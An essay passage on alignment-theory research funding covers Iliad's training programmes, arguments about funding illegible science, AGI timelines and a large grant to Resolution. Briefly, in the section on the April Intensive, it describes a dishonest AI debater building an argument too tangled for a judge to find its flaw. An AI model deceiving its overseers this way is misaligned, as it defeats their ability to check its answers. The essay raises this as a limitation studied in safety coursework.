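*Research Reflections* describes how writing a paper for the ILIAD conference helped at least one researcher by unexpectedly connecting several ideas. The researcher had admired Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets from a slight distance, but now found them "urgently interesting". The researcher also thought that the paper "leaves much to be desired".

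### The residency and its successors

Iliad's most direct attempt to create new groups was a six-week residency in London, run with PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence). According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, it was mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each would work with a mentor and write a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply for 6 to 24 months of funding to start a new research group or support another project. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely and keep their academic jobs, which removed one of the main obstacles to recruiting established scientists.

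The residency ended on 13 February 2026. A week later Iliad announced that it would be replaced by a taught course, the Intensive, and a three-month research Fellowship. It was too early to know whether the residents' proposals would win funding, so the organisers must have had other reasons for the change. Iliad said that three months would give fellows "adequate time" to produce substantial research, which suggests that the residency's six weeks had been too short. According to the listings site Opportunity Desk, fellows are again meant to produce a research proposal.

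The table compares the terms with those of the mentoring programme MATS.

| Programme | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Residency, January 2026 | 6 weeks | $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 4 weeks | $5,000 in total |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | 3 months | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | About 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing |

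The April Intensive had 20 modules, one for each day. The module on debate covers what a judge with limited time can learn from two competing AI systems. It includes a proof that, in an idealised setting, the judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an exponentially long time. Participants then study why this may fail in practice, for instance because a dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. The module is much closer to the Euclid-like demonstration that Gietelink Oldenziel wanted in 2023 than anything in the dialogue.

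About 20 people contributed to the course materials, and LessWrong credits the post that released them to Leon Lang, David Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel. One reader objected to a passage about agents whose preferences are circular, running from A to B to C and back to A. Someone can exploit such an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The passage's conclusion was that any agent that reliably avoids this kind of loss must act as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a single numerical score.

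The reader had written a post against this conclusion and was surprised that the materials did not mention it. The conclusion does seem too strong, because an agent might have no preference between some options and still avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Another module does cover what happens when some of the usual assumptions about preferences fail.

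Iliad reported that participants generally liked the April course and would recommend it, but found the teaching uneven, and that some were not convinced by the choice of topics. The organisers published selected comments, which are useful for improving a course but don't show how common each opinion was.

For the April course, Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants. The organisers looked mainly for mathematical expertise, but also for research experience, general competence and motivation. The bar was not very high. They told one person that undergraduate courses in calculus and probability, plus some self-taught algebra and analysis, would probably have been enough. They also encouraged an application from a student who did not know whether they would ever do alignment research.

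For the later 2026 programmes, Iliad said it would select people "on the basis of estimated mathematical strength". Gietelink Oldenziel's three tests of 2023, by contrast, were all about what recruits believed and cared about. Some of those beliefs may be easier to teach than mathematics, and the Intensive introduces both deep learning and the case for alignment, but concern about AI risk is harder to teach in a month. The announcements are joint work, so the change may not reflect his own view.

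Iliad expanded its programmes quickly. It scheduled Intensives for September, October and November 2026, and by August it had added three more Fellowship cohorts because it thought time was short. Lectures and exercises can serve a larger class, but every fellow needs a mentor, and Resolution is recruiting from the same small pool of experienced researchers.

Iliad also hopes to incubate new research efforts like Timaeus and Simplex. A training programme can help, since Hoogland went through MATS before starting Timaeus. But Iliad has not announced how many residents won funding, how many groups they started, or how many people found research jobs after the Intensive. By December 2026 most of the residents' first applications have probably succeeded or failed, and these figures would be the best evidence yet on whether a short programme can produce new research groups.

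## How funders should choose theory they cannot easily judge

Whether anyone starts another Timaeus depends on who will pay for it, and most people with money to give away cannot follow the mathematics. In a short post on LessWrong, Gietelink Oldenziel argued that this is the normal condition of new science and that funders respond to it badly. They want research to be legible, meaning that people can judge its promise without long specialist study. His argument goes roughly like this:

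1. If outsiders can see that a project is promising, somebody has usually done it already.
2. The new work that remains therefore looks obscure or unpromising from outside, all the more so because scientific concepts move further from common sense as a field advances.
3. Funders who insist on legible plans miss this work and get simple, short-sighted projects instead.
4. Close management of science therefore probably does worse than simple rules, such as giving money to smart people or awarding grants by lottery.

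He compared the demand for legible science to the failures in *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's book about planners who simplify what they do not understand. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) retells the opening example, in which eighteenth-century Prussian foresters replaced mixed woodland with an evenly spaced grid of Norway spruce, the tree that gave the most timber. In Scott's account, the first crop did well but later ones did poorly, because the planners had removed much of what kept the forest healthy. A research plan suffers similarly if everyone with a say over the money has to understand it, because it can then contain only what the least informed of them can follow.

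The Wolfram Institute's *How Democratic Coarse-Graining Filters Against Some of the Research That Matters Most* describes public funding agencies that must defend their budgets to legislators, who must defend their votes to constituents, so they all prefer progress that will be visible before the next election. Alignment theory has received some public money, including through the £30 million Alignment Project run by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. But much of its support comes from private donors, who have no voters to satisfy and can take larger risks if they want to.

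### Why good ideas go unused

The weakest step of the argument is the first, which assumes that scientists pursue every promising idea they can see. One commenter replied that they may leave an idea alone because working on it is low status. The commenter's example was the airborne spread of viruses such as the common cold, which researchers neglected for a long time although it is not hard to understand. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a good point and asked for more examples. The commenter named Judea Pearl's work on causality and Philip Tetlock's on forecasting, and thought that somebody could have done both twenty years earlier.

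The same commenter quoted Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, who found it curious that academics hadn't taken up any of Dai's ideas. One of these was b-money, a design for digital cash. It received one academic citation in a decade, until the inventor of Bitcoin came up with the idea independently.

Another was updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. This case is less clear. A reader who knew the academic literature pointed out that philosophers had published similar ideas, including one called "resolute choice" in 1990, and that supporters on LessWrong seemed not to know them. Dai answered that no academic had put the pieces together, but also said that nobody had found a rigorous version without serious open problems. Academic philosophers would have told a funder that the work was vague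 and partly old, while people on LessWrong would have called it one of the most promising directions in the subject.

Elsewhere, Dai has urged philosophers to make neglected problems in AI safety more legible to AI researchers and decision-makers, which may be a better use of their time than working on the problems directly. This implies that people can often fix illegibility, whereas Gietelink Oldenziel's word "inherently" suggests that they can't.

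### How much the experts can see

Another commenter, whom Gietelink Oldenziel addressed as Thomas, wanted data because stories of lucky or unlikely discoveries spread when they are good stories. He asked whether anyone had checked if Nobel laureates' research had looked promising beforehand. Gietelink Oldenziel warned that hindsight would distort such a study. He also thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claims to predict which directions will be fruitful, because they are betting against the combined judgement of other scientists.

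Thomas then drew a distinction between laypeople and other experts. Experts who are trying to find the truth can usually see why a line of research might work without spending huge amounts of time on it. If they couldn't, Thomas argued, sciences would not settle on the shared frameworks that Thomas Kuhn called paradigms. Thomas also guessed that people doing the research usually have less than one "bit" of advantage over other experts in predicting whether it will succeed, unless they have private information such as the result of a crucial experiment. (Thomas called this the belief most open to revision.)

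One bit of evidence in favour of something doubles its odds. Suppose outside experts give a project a 5% chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 19. One more bit raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Gietelink Oldenziel said that the most successful researchers seem to have many more bits than their competitors. Five more bits would raise the original odds to 32 to 19, or about 63%.

If the difference is one bit, a funder can hire a few good reviewers and learn nearly everything the applicant knows, but if it is five bits, those reviewers will reject a project that is more likely than not to succeed. Neither side of the disagreement had measurements, and Gietelink Oldenziel described his own evidence as anecdotal.

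He nevertheless thought the two of them broadly agreed, and he praised the distinction between laypeople and experts. This is a significant concession, because if experts can judge much of what laypeople cannot, a funder who doesn't know the mathematics should first look for people who do, and has less reason to give up on judging.

### Lotteries and funding people

*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives Australian figures on how often funding depends on which reviewers a proposal gets. About 9% of proposals would always win funding, 61% never would, and the other 29% depended on the reviewers. If each proposal in that last group had an even chance, about three in five grants would go to projects that another panel might have rejected.

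So reviewers agree about most proposals, as Thomas would expect, but they may still be wrong. Barnett cites Katalin Karikó, whose idea of using messenger RNA as a medicine seemed outlandish but later led to Covid vaccines and a Nobel Prize. Her case is one answer to Thomas's question about laureates, but it was picked because it is striking, so nobody can estimate a rate from it.

A partial lottery uses reviewers only for what they agree on. Suppose 5 proposals in every 100 would succeed. If reviewers reject 61 and all five good ones survive, a draw among the remaining 39 picks a good one about 13% of the time. If good proposals are as common among the rejects as among the rest, the chance stays at 5% and the review hasn't helped. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) compares real funding schemes that involve an element of chance, including the "Explorer Grants" that New Zealand's Health Research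 Council began in 2013 and a Volkswagen Foundation programme that changed its selection process in 2017. All of them aim to encourage novel ideas.

*New arguments for a pure lottery in research funding* goes further and rejects partial lotteries, arguing that researchers would still spend a great deal of time on proposals and experts would still favour their own. It proposes a pure lottery along with far more block funding, money that institutions receive without competing for each project. This might work in universities, which have already selected the people who would enter. Anyone can call themselves an alignment theorist, so a pure lottery in this field would mostly fund whoever entered.

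Gietelink Oldenziel's other simple rule was to give money to smart people. One argument for it is that project proposals are poor evidence of what scientists will do. According to Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, applicants describe what they expect a panel to find novel, and may promise one project while working on another they think is more worthwhile. But a commenter with experience of psychology and neuroscience worried that smart people tend to choose clever, interesting projects that are unlikely to be useful. The commenter would rather fund people who are both creative and practical. The commenter had also seen expert reviewers in those fields fund research they understood, which kept everyone moving in a direction that had become popular long ago. Experts are better judges than laypeople, but a funder who asks only one group of them may get 20 versions of the same idea.

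Iliad selects applicants for mathematical strength, which comes fairly close to funding people rather than projects. One application form, which takes about ten minutes, covers several of its programmes. But a fellowship costs far less than a research group, and if Iliad chooses the wrong person, the fellowship ends after a few months anyway.

### Pockets of deep expertise

In the 2023 dialogue, Gietelink Oldenziel wanted the field to back small, long-lived groups, which he called "pockets of deep expertise." He believes that much scientific progress comes from them and that outsiders can rarely see what they are doing. Just before introducing the term, he quoted a passage about how early science grew from the parts of nature that were simple enough to understand even then, such as the motion of the planets. People had once assumed that studying nature systematically would be fruitless because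 so much of the world was unpredictable, and he thought many people in alignment were making the same mistake about their subject.

A pocket's progress is often partial, which looks a lot like failure to an outsider. Its members may have solved three parts of a problem but be stuck on the fourth, so they can't answer the original question or build anything with what they know.

It also looks a lot like what Gietelink Oldenziel calls false prophets, people who claim deep expertise and produce nothing of value. Some are frauds, but others are sincere and have chosen the wrong approach. He estimated that 90 to 95% of academic science and engineering is "predictably irrelevant", statistically manipulated or otherwise bad. He called this estimate conservative but gave no source for it.

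The estimate also fits badly with his argument about illegibility. If most bad work is *predictably* irrelevant, somebody can predict it, and a funder who found that person could discard nine projects in ten before making any grants. Perhaps bad work is easy to recognise and the hard part is choosing among the rest, which would be a more modest and more plausible claim than the one in his post.

He advised funders to think like venture capitalists and make a broad range of highly specific bets. If 20 independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

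The chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether the projects are independent. Suppose all 20 rely on the same assumption about how neural networks learn, which has an even chance of being true. Each project has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false, so each still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 44%. If the assumption has only a one in four chance of being true, and each project has a 20% chance of success if it is, the chance of at least one success is about 25%. The expected number of successes is one in all three cases, but the funder is more likely to end up with no successes when the projects share an assumption.

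Judging projects still helps. If a funder has one bit of evidence in favour of each project it picks, ten independent grants give it a 63% chance of at least one success, almost the same as 20 grants to projects it has not examined. Venture capitalists work hard to get this kind of information, and they can see fairly soon from a start-up's sales whether customers want the product. A funder of theory lacks this advantage, because decades can pass before anyone knows whether a correct theorem about idealised agents helps to make an AI system safe.

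Funders can find out whether a theorem is correct more easily than whether it matters, because they can ask other mathematicians, or increasingly a computer, to check the proof. To judge whether it matters, Gietelink Oldenziel would look for researchers who can explain in detail why other approaches will not work. A false prophet may be good at this too, so the explanation has to include a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, a funder could ask each group to write down where a rival's project will get stuck in the next year, and then compare the answers with what happened. The funder could also ask specialists from a neighbouring field whether a group has really solved what it says it has, and whether anyone had solved it before. Each check would provide a bit or two of information at best, but the figures above suggest that even one bit is worth having.

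### How much time is left

Pockets of deep expertise take many years to develop, and Gietelink Oldenziel has become much less confident that the field has that long. He once bet Daniel Kokotajlo that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive by mid-2030. The bet probably dates from 2022, since a reader who replied thought AGI was about eight years away and gave it even odds by 2030. Gietelink Oldenziel paid $1,000 and would get back $1,100 in real terms if he won, so he would break even on average if the chance of no AGI by then was 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. The bet is only a rough guide to what he believed, because people also make bets like this to put their views on record.

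In a later comment, probably from 2024, he guessed that superintelligence would arrive between 2028 and 2032. Iliad's announcement of extra fellowships, which the author index *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* dates to 14 August 2026, opens with "Timelines are short". The index lists the announcement the way it lists joint posts, so the wording may not be his. *Superintelligence this Christmas*, published under his name alone five weeks later, goes further.

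The time available affects every long project at once. Suppose the 20 independent projects all need until 2030 to produce results. With a 91% chance of having that long, the chance of at least one useful success is about 58%. With a 20% chance, it is about 13%, and adding more projects of the same length hardly helps.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that researchers who cannot finish an agenda in time may still be able to hand it to AI systems that can. Even a very incomplete agenda would give those systems something to work on, and without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter.

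This seems right, but it works only for agendas that somebody has written down clearly enough to pass on. A pocket whose knowledge is mainly in four people's heads is hard to pass on. Short timelines therefore give funders a reason to pay for the explaining that Dai recommends, even if only a few people understood the research at first.

### The grant to Resolution

In 2026 Resolution, which includes much of Timaeus, announced a $160 million grant for theory from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The base is about 760 times the $142,000 that Timaeus started with. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

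But nobody could have found 760 teams. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers to start new groups already limits how much money funders can spend. They want to automate part of the research, so that funders can pay for computing to do some of the work that would otherwise require more researchers. Coding agents can now run experiments, and the founders also point to AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that AI can contribute to theory.

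They think theory makes automation safer to rely on because it gives people a second way to reject bad results. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If experiments pass all the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, 10 good ideas and 99 bad ones remain. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the experiments' mistakes, using both leaves about 10 bad ideas, and a person who picks one of the remaining ideas at random has about an even chance of getting a good one.

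Both checks can fail for the same reason, for instance if everyone started from the wrong definition of safe behaviour. The founders accept much of this. They expect their proofs to be about simplified models, suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and are not confident that automation will work in time.

The grant follows Gietelink Oldenziel's advice in one respect. Resolution is considering at least five areas, from learning theory to game theory, and its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. They also expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another, which could help a group that has solved every part of its problem except the fourth. Good evidence that alignment is very hard would also count as a useful result.

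But the areas share a leader, a funder and a reliance on automation. Five independent groups with a 5% chance each would have a 23% chance of at least one success. Suppose that working together doubles each group's chance to 10% if automation arrives in time, but that all five fail if it doesn't. If there is an even chance of automation arriving in time, the chance of at least one success is about 20%, so the gain from collaboration roughly offsets the added risk. These numbers are invented, and collaboration might help much more, but they suggest that one organisation with five teams is a less diverse set of bets than it appears.

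Coefficient Giving can easily check the conditions on the extra $52 million by counting new staff and looking at computing bills, without understanding any singular learning theory. The conditions don't force researchers to promise theorems by a certain date, but an organisation could meet both while all its research was going in the wrong direction.

The base grant also includes some money for Resolution to fund outside alignment research and shared infrastructure for the field. This part is closest to what Gietelink Oldenziel asked for. Resolution's researchers are better placed than most donors to recognise a pocket of deep expertise, although they may be slow to fund people who think their whole approach is mistaken. The effect will depend on the size of the budget, which Resolution describes only as small.
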